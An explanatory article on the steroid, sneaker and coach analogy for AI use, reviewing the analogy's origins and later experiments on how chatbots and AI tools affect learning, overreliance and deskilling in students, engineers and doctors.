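# The steroid, sneaker and coach analogy for AI use, by Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild

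## What does the steroid, sneaker and coach analogy say?

The steroid, sneaker and coach analogy sorts uses of artificial intelligence by how they affect the user's own ability. A steroid raises performance now but leaves the person less able later. A sneaker raises performance while the person wears it but doesn't change their own ability. A coach makes the person better at the task, even after the coaching stops. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research in New York City published the analogy in 2023. They were thinking mainly of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

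Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild first posted the analogy in a draft, *Steroids, Sneakers, Coach*, dated 20 September 2023, on SSRN, an online archive of working papers. They published the finished essay, *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*, in the management magazine Harvard Business Review on 4 December 2023. Both versions open with that year's debate between people who feared that AI would take away workers' jobs and skills and people who hoped it would supercharge workers. They treat the fear and the hope as two ends of one spectrum.

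Most of the changes between the draft and the magazine version are small. For example, Nike's carbon-soled running shoes make runners 3% faster in the draft and 4–5% faster in the magazine. A more substantial change is that Hofman and colleagues no longer claim sneaker-like tools have "no long-term negative effects", as they did in the draft. The magazine version has a narrower claim that is easier to test, which is that these tools avoid the long-term harm of deskilling. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work.

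### The three categories

In the steroid example, a student is assigned to read a passage and critique it. The student pastes the passage into ChatGPT, asks for a critique and hands in whatever comes back. This takes an instant but defeats the purpose of the exercise. Hofman and colleagues write that the student "might never acquire (or slowly lose)" the ability to critique a text and to write clearly.

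Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild illustrate the sneaker with an analyst who runs an international survey and receives free-text answers in 20 languages. An LLM can translate the answers into one language, score them as positive or negative and pull out the main themes, which saves a lot of time. The analyst still supplies the judgment and curiosity.

In the coach example, an IT professional prepares for a certification test on a complicated new system. An LLM trained on the system's documentation writes practice questions, adjusts them as the learner improves and gives feedback on the answers. The learner keeps the skill after the sessions end. Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild place the coach at the best end of the spectrum and the steroid at the worst.

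### Two measurements

The phrase "worse off in the long term" leaves the comparison unclear. One way to define the categories more precisely is to measure how people perform with the tool and how they score on a later unaided test, then compare both results with those of a control group that did the same work without AI.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates nearly the same quantities, the immediate output (such as an essay or code) and the person's unassisted capability before and after a period of use. This follows an older distinction in the science of learning between performance and learning, either of which can rise without the other. Performance is what learners can do during practice, while learning is what they can still do after a delay and under different conditions.

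In an invented example, a class of students learning to write critiques starts at 40 points out of 100. Half the class, the controls, practise by hand and average 65 on their homework and 60 on an unaided test a month later. The other half practise with a chatbot and average 85 on the homework. Their score on the unaided test then determines whether the chatbot counts as a steroid, a sneaker or a coach.

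| Group | Homework | Later unaided test | Gap to controls, unaided | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 65 | 60 | | |
| Chatbot users, outcome A | 85 | 50 | −10 | Steroid |
| Chatbot users, outcome B | 85 | 60 | 0 | Sneaker |
| Chatbot users, outcome C | 85 | 70 | +10 | Coach |

The homework score is 85 in all three outcomes, so a teacher who sees only homework cannot tell a steroid from a coach.

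A tool can be a coach without improving performance while people are using it. If the chatbot users had averaged 55 on the homework, because the tool kept asking questions and withheld answers, and then 70 on the test, it would still count as a coach. It is also hard to show that a tool is a sneaker, because that means finding no difference on the later test. In a small class, a real loss of three points could easily go undetected.

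The result also depends on which skill the test covers. The survey analyst probably never read 20 languages, so leaving the translation to AI takes away no skill. But an analyst who stops pulling themes out of hundreds of raw answers might get worse at it, and on a test of that skill, the authors' example of a sneaker could count as a steroid.

The control group matters because students can improve with a chatbot and still end up worse off than they would have been without it. In outcome A, the chatbot users went from 40 to 50, so a before-and-after test would show that they got better at writing critiques. But classmates who worked by hand reached 60. In the extreme case, a student never learns to write at all. That student has lost no skill, but is still well behind where ordinary homework would have led.

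Medicine has separate words for these harms. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) uses "deskilling" for the erosion of a capability a clinician already has and "never-skilling" for the failure to form one. Greengrass also uses "mis-skilling" for cases where a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into later reasoning. The sports analogy has no obvious place for mis-skilling, although it would show up as a low score on an unaided test with the right questions. The student in the steroid example could suffer either of the first two harms, so deskilling in the wide sense has to cover both.

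### One technology, three uses

The comparison with sport is imperfect, as Hofman and colleagues point out, because steroids, sneakers and coaches are easy to tell apart, while AI tools are often "small variations on the same underlying technology". Choices about design and use can therefore move a tool from one end of the spectrum to the other. The student with the homework passage and the IT professional with the practice questions could both be using the same chatbot, so it makes more sense to apply the three labels to uses than to products.

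If the labels describe ways of using AI, people need some way to decide which uses are acceptable. The authors predict that norms will emerge, as they did for the calculator. Almost everyone would accept a banker using a calculator for compound interest, but not a child using one while learning to add. The authors expect similar rules for AI, and expect them to shift as the tools improve, much as web search slowly became an acceptable substitute for the library. In the magazine version, they also warn employers that a workforce with only one way to solve a problem is vulnerable, and that business leaders will have to say when AI is appropriate.

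The calculator rule was contested for years. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. The American mathematics teachers' council accepted calculators in its 1989 standards. The resulting rule is mostly about order. Children usually learn arithmetic before they are allowed to leave it to a calculator, and the banker has already learned it.

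The authors' other prediction is that priorities will evolve. People once admired anyone who could do long division or spell obscure words unaided. Now most people have a calculator and a spell checker within reach, and tools that some had feared were steroids have become "less of a concern". People put the time they saved into other skills. The authors expect AI to cause similar shifts, and the magazine version gives programming as an example. As tools write more of the code, detailed knowledge of a language's syntax may lose value, and engineers can concentrate on designing whole systems.

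The calculator's results on the two measurements don't have to change for this to happen. People who have always used one may well do worse at long division on paper than people who practised it for years, so the calculator can still be a steroid. That can stop mattering because almost nobody sets that test any more.

It is less clear how much arithmetic skill people lost. Osano (2026) assumes in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, that mental arithmetic suffered, but Kelly and Burkell find a lack of empirical evidence that calculators made people worse at it.

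The argument about priorities depends on the tool being reliable and available, and on there being some other skill worth the time it frees up. The authors mention the first condition but more or less take the second for granted.

### If there is no higher skill to move to

By 2026, several writers denied that AI meets the condition about other skills. Fan (2026) makes the fullest argument in *The Recovery Mechanism*. Teachers commonly rank mental work using Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering, understanding and applying up to analysing, evaluating and creating. Fan argues that every earlier technology took over something low on this scale but couldn't do the work above it, so schools could respond by teaching the next level up. When calculators took over computation, mathematics teaching moved towards concepts and problem-solving. When search engines made facts easy to find, teachers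 turned to judging sources.

A student can now ask an LLM where five papers contradict one another, or for the strongest counterargument to a thesis. Both tasks are at the top of the scale, and Fan concludes that "there is no higher cognitive floor to retreat to." The supporting data come from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, which analysed 574,740 student conversations. Creating made up 39.8% of what students delegated, analysing 30.2% and remembering 1.8%. These figures are good evidence that students hand over higher-level work, but they don't measure whether the same students could do that work alone, before or after delegating it. Fan is clear that such data do not measure learning.

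Osano draws a similar conclusion from the history of the calculator, arguing that handing over arithmetic stayed safe because students learned the basics first and because the calculator could do nothing else. Students still had to learn to set up models and construct proofs. Generative AI, by contrast, offers plausible output at every level. A calculator is also reliable within its domain and gives no answers outside it, whereas an LLM can be fluently wrong without any sign that it has passed the limits of its competence.

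Kelly and Burkell see a closer parallel in the navigation system, which takes over the whole task of finding the way. They cite a review that found an association between heavier GPS use and both poorer knowledge of the surroundings and a weaker sense of direction. The review also found that people who navigate badly use GPS more, so the effects of GPS cannot explain the whole association.

The same objection applies to jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of how much remote work AI agents can complete, contrasts AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did calculations by hand but could not do the other jobs open to them. An AI able to automate all of today's remote work would probably have general skills like a person's, and could take over new jobs as they appear.

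This is a serious problem for the programming example. An engineer who gives up syntax to work on architecture is safe only as long as architecture still requires an engineer. The calculator precedent can't settle whether it will, because calculators could never do the higher-level work that people moved on to.

The most direct reply is Cordasco's *No, AI won't deskill students*, from June 2026, after the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude. Cordasco (2026) argues that the need for a skill depends on whether AI is reliably good at the task. If it is, people probably no longer need the skill, and losing it matters no more than forgetting how to work out square roots on paper. If it is not, they still need the skill, and marking gives students a reason to learn it, because those who cannot catch the AI's mistakes hand in bad work. On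 this view, skills survive where they are useful, and people don't have to find a higher-level skill to replace each one that a machine takes over.

Cordasco admits a messier case, in which a student discovers too late to learn a skill that they need it. He blames the marking, which let fluent but empty work pass. That seems right, but it weakens his argument. The first half of his dilemma assumes that somebody can tell when AI is reliable, and the second assumes an assessment that exposes students who cannot do the work. Homework scores like those in the table above do not expose them.

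His reply also depends on judgment being a separate skill from production. Editors can say what is wrong with novels they couldn't write, and football coaches were often mediocre players. Students could therefore learn to judge AI's work by practicing while a teacher corrects them. Osano gives reason to think this is true for only some tasks. A student who couldn't have solved a differential equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it back in. No such check exists for whether a population's growth follows an exponential or a logistic curve. Deciding that takes roughly the competence needed to build the model, and AI is most tempting for tasks like this.

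Osano's rule may therefore be the best defence. It says that students should build a skill before they delegate it, and should delegate only as much as they can independently verify. The rule does not depend on there being a higher skill to move to. It keeps the calculator story's norm that a child learns to add before getting the calculator, but drops the expectation that better skills will always replace old ones. People would then have to keep many skills that machines also have. Osano leaves open whether understanding really has to come from doing the work by hand or whether mathematics has simply always been taught that way.

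Fan allows that the blocked-exit picture "may be too pessimistic" and suggests that the scale may need new levels, such as judging which problems are worth solving, or knowing what evidence one trusts and what one is prepared to be wrong about. These are plausible things to teach, but the suggestion works only while AI remains poor at them. In the later, more cautious paper, Fan treats these ideas as hypotheses and says it is an open empirical question whether delegation erodes skill formation.

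Part of the worry is also smaller for a society than for a single student. Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, notes that nobody knows how to make a pencil, because foresters, millers, miners and chemists each hold a piece of the knowledge. People have long relied on others for skills they lack. Cordasco makes the related point that some surgeons and pilots must keep their skills for emergencies, even if machines normally do the work. He would also protect some early stages of learning.

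Somebody has to choose those people and those stages. Schliesser (2026), in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*, complains that Cordasco's argument makes the hard social and political questions disappear. He cites Plato's story of the god Theuth, who invents writing, and King Thamus, who decides whether the Egyptians should have it. The king judges because inventors see mainly the benefits of what they have made. Hofman and colleagues write that "we have decided to let some skills atrophy". They assign business leaders to set norms at work but don't name anyone to do so in schools.

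## How do the authors argue for tools that teach, and what had their experiments shown?

Norms for using AI may take years to settle, but the people who build a tool can change its effects much sooner. This is the first reason Hofman and colleagues give for thinking that AI need not work like a steroid. They also offer some evidence from experiments on shopping for cars and practising mathematics.

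### The argument from design

Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild argue, roughly, that a tool's design affects what people notice while they work and what they still have to do themselves. People tend to get better at what they notice and practise, so a small change in design can change what they learn, even if the finished work looks the same. Designers can use such changes to move a tool from steroid towards coach.

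The main example is the spell checker. If software silently corrects every mistake as a person types, Hofman and colleagues write in the draft, "you are unlikely to learn how to spell correctly." Most spell checkers instead mark the word and offer a correction, so someone who types "accomodate" sees the mistake and the right spelling before accepting it. The finished text is the same either way, but marking the word gives the writer a chance to learn.

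The draft has another example, satellite navigation, which the magazine version leaves out. The map often turns so that the road ahead always points up the screen. A driver who switches to "north up" stops the map from turning and has a better chance of learning how the streets fit together. This setting is optional, so it helps only drivers who already want to learn.

Hofman and colleagues give no evidence that marked misspellings teach spelling or that fixed maps teach geography. Both claims are plausible, but people can notice a correction without learning from it, as when a writer clicks through a document's red underlines and remembers none of the corrections.

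In January 2024, Hofman gave a short talk at the Microsoft Research Forum, *Augmenting Human Cognition and Decision Making with AI*, in which his example of a steroid was "forgetting how to spell if you over-rely on spell check." The magazine essay, published a month earlier, had treated the spell checker as close to a coach. Hofman's example of a sneaker in the talk was autocomplete for awkward programming syntax, which could just as easily leave a beginner unable to write the syntax at all.

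The two classifications of the spell checker are compatible, because the essay is about how the software presents an error and the talk is about how a person responds to it. They also support the earlier point that the labels fit uses better than products, since two people can see the same red underlines and only one of them may learn to spell better. A designer can change how many users learn, and the only way to measure that is to try the designs on many people and test their spelling afterwards.

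### Choosing a car with an LLM

The evidence in the essay's passage on design comes from an experiment on search. Spatharioti, Rothschild, Goldstein and Hofman first reported it in a July 2023 preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

The researchers asked 90 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine running a delivery service in a city. Five times, the workers chose between two sport utility vehicles. The correct choice was always the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers gave 51 workers, chosen at random, access to GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, and gave the others an ordinary search engine.

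The first four choices were easy for the model. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task called for the cargo space with the rear seats down, but the model often gave the figure with them up, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Ordinary search | LLM search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
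| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the 4Runner choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the easy choices, people with the LLM took about half the time and did as well as the others (the difference between 92% and 95% could easily be due to chance). On the choice involving the 4Runner, about half of the people with the LLM chose the wrong car.

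In that last choice, 27 of the 51 people with the LLM received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24, or 47%, received accurate information and chose correctly. Most of the people who were misled after a single query had pasted in the whole question, while those who put it in their own words, or asked for one measurement at a time, tended to get the right figures. Nobody who saw a wrong answer asked again, so those who chose correctly had been lucky in how they asked and had not caught a mistake. Afterwards the two groups rated the reliability of their results almost identically.

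This is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The pay, a flat $4 with no bonus for correct choices, does not seem to explain it. People using ordinary search earned the same and still got the 4Runner right 93% of the time, often because the links took them to pages that compared the two cars side by side.

The second experiment tested a remedy called confidence-based highlighting, an idea borrowed from spell checkers. An LLM writes in small pieces and assigns a probability to each piece it might write next. Spatharioti and colleagues used these probabilities to colour the measurements in the answers, red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less and green if it was higher. They had to use the older GPT-3 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5.

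This time 120 people made three choices each, and the third was the difficult one. Without highlighting, 26% chose the right car, compared with 58% with red and green highlighting and 53% with red alone. Most of the improvement came from people who saw red highlighting and asked the model again. On the difficult choice, 31 people with highlighting began by asking the model to compare the two cars directly. On the same choice, 15 people with highlighting made a useful follow-up query, up from 5 on the previous choice, when the model's answer had been right. Without highlighting, 19 people began by asking for a direct comparison on both choices, and only 2 of them followed up on either.

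A very simple cue can get people to check, which is the first half of the argument from design. It's less clear how much the cue would help outside the experiment. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult choice, so anyone who asked again would usually get the right answer. In ordinary use, asking the same model again could well produce the same mistake. The researchers also made sure that the errors came with low probabilities. Spatharioti and colleagues warn that these probabilities don't always track correctness, and the experiment didn't test how people respond to a wrong number highlighted in green. Even with the highlighting, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

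In his talk, Hofman said that highlighting improved people's choices while "leaving all other measures unaffected." However, the paper reports that follow-up queries took extra time, and that people with highlighting rated their experience at 3.7 or 3.9, compared with 4.2 for those without it. With only about 40 people in each group, the rating gaps could be chance, but the groups could also have been too small to detect a real dislike of being warned.

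The bigger problem is that Hofman and colleagues present highlighting as an example of how careful design can "minimize or avoid harmful long-term effects," but the experiment was about errors people made on the spot. Overreliance and deskilling are different harms. A person can trust a wrong number today and be just as good at research next year, or use a perfectly accurate tool for years and forget how to work without it.

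The researchers never took the tool away, so the experiment can't establish that LLM search is a sneaker, although Hofman called it "sort of" a sneaker scenario. Participants made their choices, filled in a survey and left. To test this, the researchers would have had to bring both groups back later, give everyone ordinary search and see whether the LLM users had become slower or more careless. A similar test would show whether highlighting is a coach. If people who had used it kept checking numbers after the colours disappeared, they would have learned something from it.

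The models in these experiments are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 answered without looking anything up, while later search tools read web pages and link to them, so they probably wouldn't make the 4Runner mistake. The finding that nobody double-checked a fluent answer is more likely to still hold. People may even check less as errors become rarer, but an experiment with a single planted error per person can't show that.

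### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

The authors' main evidence that an LLM can be a coach is a mathematics study that included an unaided test, *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, including Goldstein and Hofman. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited about 1,200 people online. They published the study in 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI in education.

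EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, from an education technology publisher that admits to a commercial interest in AI, describes the procedure. The 1,202 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, worked on two practice problems in the style of the SAT, the American college admissions test. They then played a game for one minute and answered two new problems of the same kinds without help. All the questions were multiple choice, and they involved tasks like finding the average speed of a journey in several stages, or a missing measurement when the average is known.

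The researchers varied when people saw help during practice and what kind of help they saw. Some people had to try each problem before seeing any help, and others saw the help first. The help was either the correct answer alone, the answer with an explanation from standard GPT-4, or the answer with an explanation from GPT-4 instructed to teach like a good tutor. Each combination of order and help had its own group, so there were six groups of about 200 people.

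The special instructions told the model to avoid formulas that a learner would have to memorise and to make up convenient numbers where the problem left something unspecified. Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of someone who drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns at 60. A standard explanation might give the formula 2ab/(a + b), which comes to 40. The tutor's way would be to pretend that the town is 60 miles away. The trip out then takes two hours and the trip back one, which makes 120 miles in three hours, or 40 miles an hour. (The example is invented, but Hofman describes the same contrast in his talk.)

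People who had seen explanations did better on the unaided test than people who had seen only answers. With every kind of help, people who tried the problem first did better on the test than those who saw the help first. EdTech Evolved reports that, among people who received explanations, accuracy was more than 10% higher for those who tried first, but it isn't clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

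Kumar and colleagues were surprised that explanations helped even people who read them before trying the practice problem. Reading an explanation first could lead people to agree with it without learning anything, but these people still had to work through the problem afterwards, which may be why the explanations helped them.

The special instructions made less difference. Hofman reports only "directional evidence" for a small boost, and that caution seems right. With 200 people answering two questions each, two groups could easily differ by three or four points by chance. EdTech Evolved is less careful and says the customised version helped people even more.

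Kumar and colleagues attribute the gains to people adopting the strategies they had been shown. About half of those who read an explanation used its method on the test (51% with the standard version and 47% with the customised one), while 72% of those who saw only answers guessed or used some other method. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't quite prove it, because people weren't randomly assigned to adopt a strategy, and stronger participants may have been quicker to pick one up. People who read explanations also felt they had learned more and found the test easier.

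In a second experiment, added in a later revision, Kumar and colleagues tested explanations with arithmetic mistakes and wrong final answers. People who read these learned less than people who read correct explanations, but still more than people who saw only the right answer, even though EdTech Evolved had predicted that such errors would hurt learning.

This contrasts with the 4Runner, where one wrong number was enough to ruin the decision. The difference is probably that the car buyers needed the number itself, while the learners needed a method, and dividing the total distance by the total time is still the right method even if the model gets the division wrong. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusion to "certain types of errors", and an explanation that teaches the wrong method could be much more harmful.

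Judged by the unaided test, then, the explanations count as a coach. But the result is narrower than the essay makes it sound.

During practice, the comparison group learned only whether their answers were right and, if not, what the correct answer was. The Decoder's news report on the study, *From AI to A+*, points out that no group received ordinary textbook explanations. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of an LLM from the benefit of having any explanation. GPT-4 would probably have been a real improvement for someone practising alone with an answer key, but a student with a decent textbook or a teacher might have gained nothing from it.

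The test also came about a minute after practice, following a short game, when a method someone had just read would still be fresh. It therefore provides almost no evidence of what participants would remember a week later. The draft's description of them as "students learning new math concepts" is generous too. They were online workers doing high school problems, and many had presumably seen the material years before, so an explanation may have worked as a reminder for them.

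GPT-4 is also several generations old, but that probably matters less here than in the search study. It already explained these types of problem correctly and coherently, so a better model would have had little to improve. The advantage of trying first also depends more on how people learn than on which model writes the explanation.

That advantage is the authors' best support for their argument about design. The same model gave the same kind of help, but how much people learned from it depended on when they saw it. A designer could build a product that holds back the explanation until the learner has made an attempt.

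However, none of the six groups used GPT-4 as a steroid, so the study doesn't show a tool moving from steroid to coach. Everyone had to attempt the practice problems, and nobody could do as the student in the essay does and paste one into a chatbot, then hand in the result. The researchers also decided who tried the problems before getting help. Students using an ordinary chatbot decide that for themselves, and a student with homework due in ten minutes will probably ask for the answer.

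## Do later experiments find steroids, sneakers and coaches?

In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students can simply ask a chatbot for the answers. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, came out in 2024 and appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

### Answers and hints

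The students had four 90-minute sessions over one semester. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor version of the same model, instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers gave the tutor the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes.

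| Practised with | Practice score out of 100 | Unaided exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-4 tutor | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, so it was a steroid. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about level with the control group. A tool built as a coach had performed as a sneaker. (The estimate for the tutor isn't exact, and a loss of three points or a gain of two would also fit the data.)

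The students didn't notice any of this. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues trace the loss to copying. Students most often asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?", and it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered practice scores, and simple arithmetic errors lowered them about as much as errors of logic. Students who were following the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors, so many were probably just copying.

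The evidence that copying caused the loss is weaker than the evidence that the loss occurred. On problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could easily be chance, so the chatbot's errors may have caused some of the loss. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, so they would raise practice scores further, but students who copy correct answers would still miss the practice.

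### Learning without much effort

The Turkish results suggest that a coach has to make the learner work. Most people seem to agree. Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, described a writing experiment to 150 people, and 65% predicted that participants would learn more by practising alone than with AI. Many who made this prediction said AI would crowd out effort.

Lira and colleagues, who include Daniel Goldstein, one of the analogy's authors, then ran the experiment with 2,238 adults. Everyone read a short lesson on five principles of effective writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter themselves, others used an AI tool that instantly revised the letter using those principles, and the rest didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI, with money at stake.

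The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average writer to about the 65th percentile, and it was 0.41 a day later. The AI therefore acted as a coach, judged by how people wrote without it. Those who practised with AI also made only about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice, so the forecasters were right about the effort but wrong about the learning.

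The size of the benefit depends on how the letters are judged. GPT-4o scored them on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, so the scores may reward people for picking up the tool's habits. Human raters broadly agreed with the scores, and Claude's ratings gave similar results. But letters from the AI group had only a small, though real, advantage when other people chose which of two letters was more likely to get its writer an interview. They won 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters from people who had practised alone.

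Practising alone was also a weak comparison, since people who did it performed no better a day later than those who skipped practice. A further experiment therefore used 49 professional editors, with an average of 25 years' experience, who rewrote participants' letters and commented on them. People who practised with AI still scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the later test than those who had an editor, although the two groups tied on the interview question. This partly answers the complaint that learners in the authors' mathematics study had no good explanations except the AI's.

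Lira and colleagues then ran an experiment with 2,003 people in which some did no practice and only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten, which they couldn't edit. This group did as well on the unaided test as people who had practised with the tool, both on the same day and a day later.

So a coach doesn't have to make the learner work, at least not while it is helping. The people who practised alone worked hardest but improved little, probably because nothing in the exercise showed them what a better letter looked like. A good cover letter shows how it was written, so the reader can use its short sentences and bold type next time. A mathematics answer such as "40 miles an hour" doesn't show how anyone reached it, and Lira and colleagues doubt that examples would work as well in mathematics or programming.

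The participants also knew that a paid test without AI was coming, and they could practise for as long as they liked. In Turkey, the practice scores counted towards students' final grades along with the exam, so copying an answer had an immediate benefit.

### Learning on the job

Employers usually pay for finished work and often want it quickly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how that kind of pressure affects learning. They gave 52 software engineers two small tasks that required Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. None of the engineers had used it before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The engineers knew that a quiz would follow, but they were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

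On the quiz, engineers who had used AI scored 50% and the others scored 67%. The lower score fits the harm in the steroid analogy, but the AI users didn't get much of the boost. They finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference could be chance.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. If so, the engineers with AI missed practice in the skill they would most need to check AI's code.

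Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens. Four engineers handed all the coding to the assistant, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They were nearly as fast and averaged 65%. Two let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaging 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to work, so the better engineers may have asked better questions. Even the seven who asked about concepts only matched the quiz scores of the engineers who had no AI, which fits the analogy's description of a sneaker.

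Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, acknowledges that a quiz right after the task may not predict long-term skill. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports on students who took a quiz right after the session and again later. On one task, the 29 students with AI took about half as long as the 26 without it. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of code from their own work, compared with 85% of the others. By the later quiz, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line of code doesn't show that a student can program, but the AI group also scored lower on the whole quiz both times.

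### A week later, and over several years

People who worked with AI sometimes still do better after a delay. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared students who studied with and without access to AI and then took an unaided test. Students with access learned about a quarter more in the session, and a smaller gain remained a week later. However, some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Fan notes that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

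The largest trial with a delayed test took place in middle schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, in spring 2026. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 students spend a class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice program with videos, exercises and worked solutions. A randomly chosen half also had an AI tutor that suggested a first step and guided them through their mistakes. Separately, half the students had to get three questions right in a row before they could move on. This rule was meant to make copying less useful, since students would still have to solve the next question.

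The tutor slowed students down. They reached fewer questions but got more of them right. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the attempt after a mistake. They also took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer.

A week later, the students took a four-question test without help. Among those under the rule, 40.2% of the tutor group correctly answered the question on the first exercise they practised, compared with 37.0% of the others. If the tutor had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6 or 7 times in 100, so this is only weak evidence that the tutor acted as a coach. Without the rule, the tutor made almost no difference.

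The gain looks tiny, but practising the exercise raised scores on the same kind of question by only about four points. The comparison group also had a good practice program with worked solutions. An experiment with one class period and one test question per exercise can't show much more than this.

The rule without the tutor raised the share of students who got three in a row on the first exercise by almost 29 percentage points. But students under the rule did no better a week later, so the practice score was misleading.

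Students sent the Turkish tutor more messages than the plain chatbot and spent 13% more time with it. Oreopoulos and colleagues wonder whether the tutor failed to teach more because students lost interest when it wouldn't give them the answer, but this usage suggests they stayed interested. They may have relied on the hints for steps they would later need to find themselves.

These experiments cover at most a few hours of study. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked at ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics program from the education publisher McGraw Hill, where most of them work. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to work through on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative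 to graph problems.

Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% on supervised tests and rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. Widespread use of AI as a steroid would produce this pattern, and it is hard to think of a change in teaching that would produce both results. But Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, and the 25% figure comes from only 6,698 answers, so the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

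### Losing a skill

The people in these studies were mostly learning something new. Testing whether AI makes people lose an ability they already have is harder, because it requires experts and time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI tools. In the three months before the tools arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they used AI on some days and worked without it on others. In the first three months of this period, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients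 they examined on days without AI.

This looks like a steroid, but the study had no control group of doctors who never used AI during the same months. The patients were also slightly younger after the tools arrived, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that a general trend, a seasonal effect or other changes in the patients could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient hardly changed.

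A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, as it would with a coach, but the tool helped only while the doctors used it, like a sneaker. For the six experienced doctors, AI made no clear difference at any stage.

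The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are precise enough to make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. But unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian trial ignored anything under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to spotting very small adenomas. It also had no control group without AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after they stopped using AI. For now, AI and other causes are about equally plausible explanations for the Polish drop.

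### What separates the good results from the bad

The learning experiments differed in what the AI supplied, what people stood to gain during practice, and how long the researchers waited before the last unaided test.

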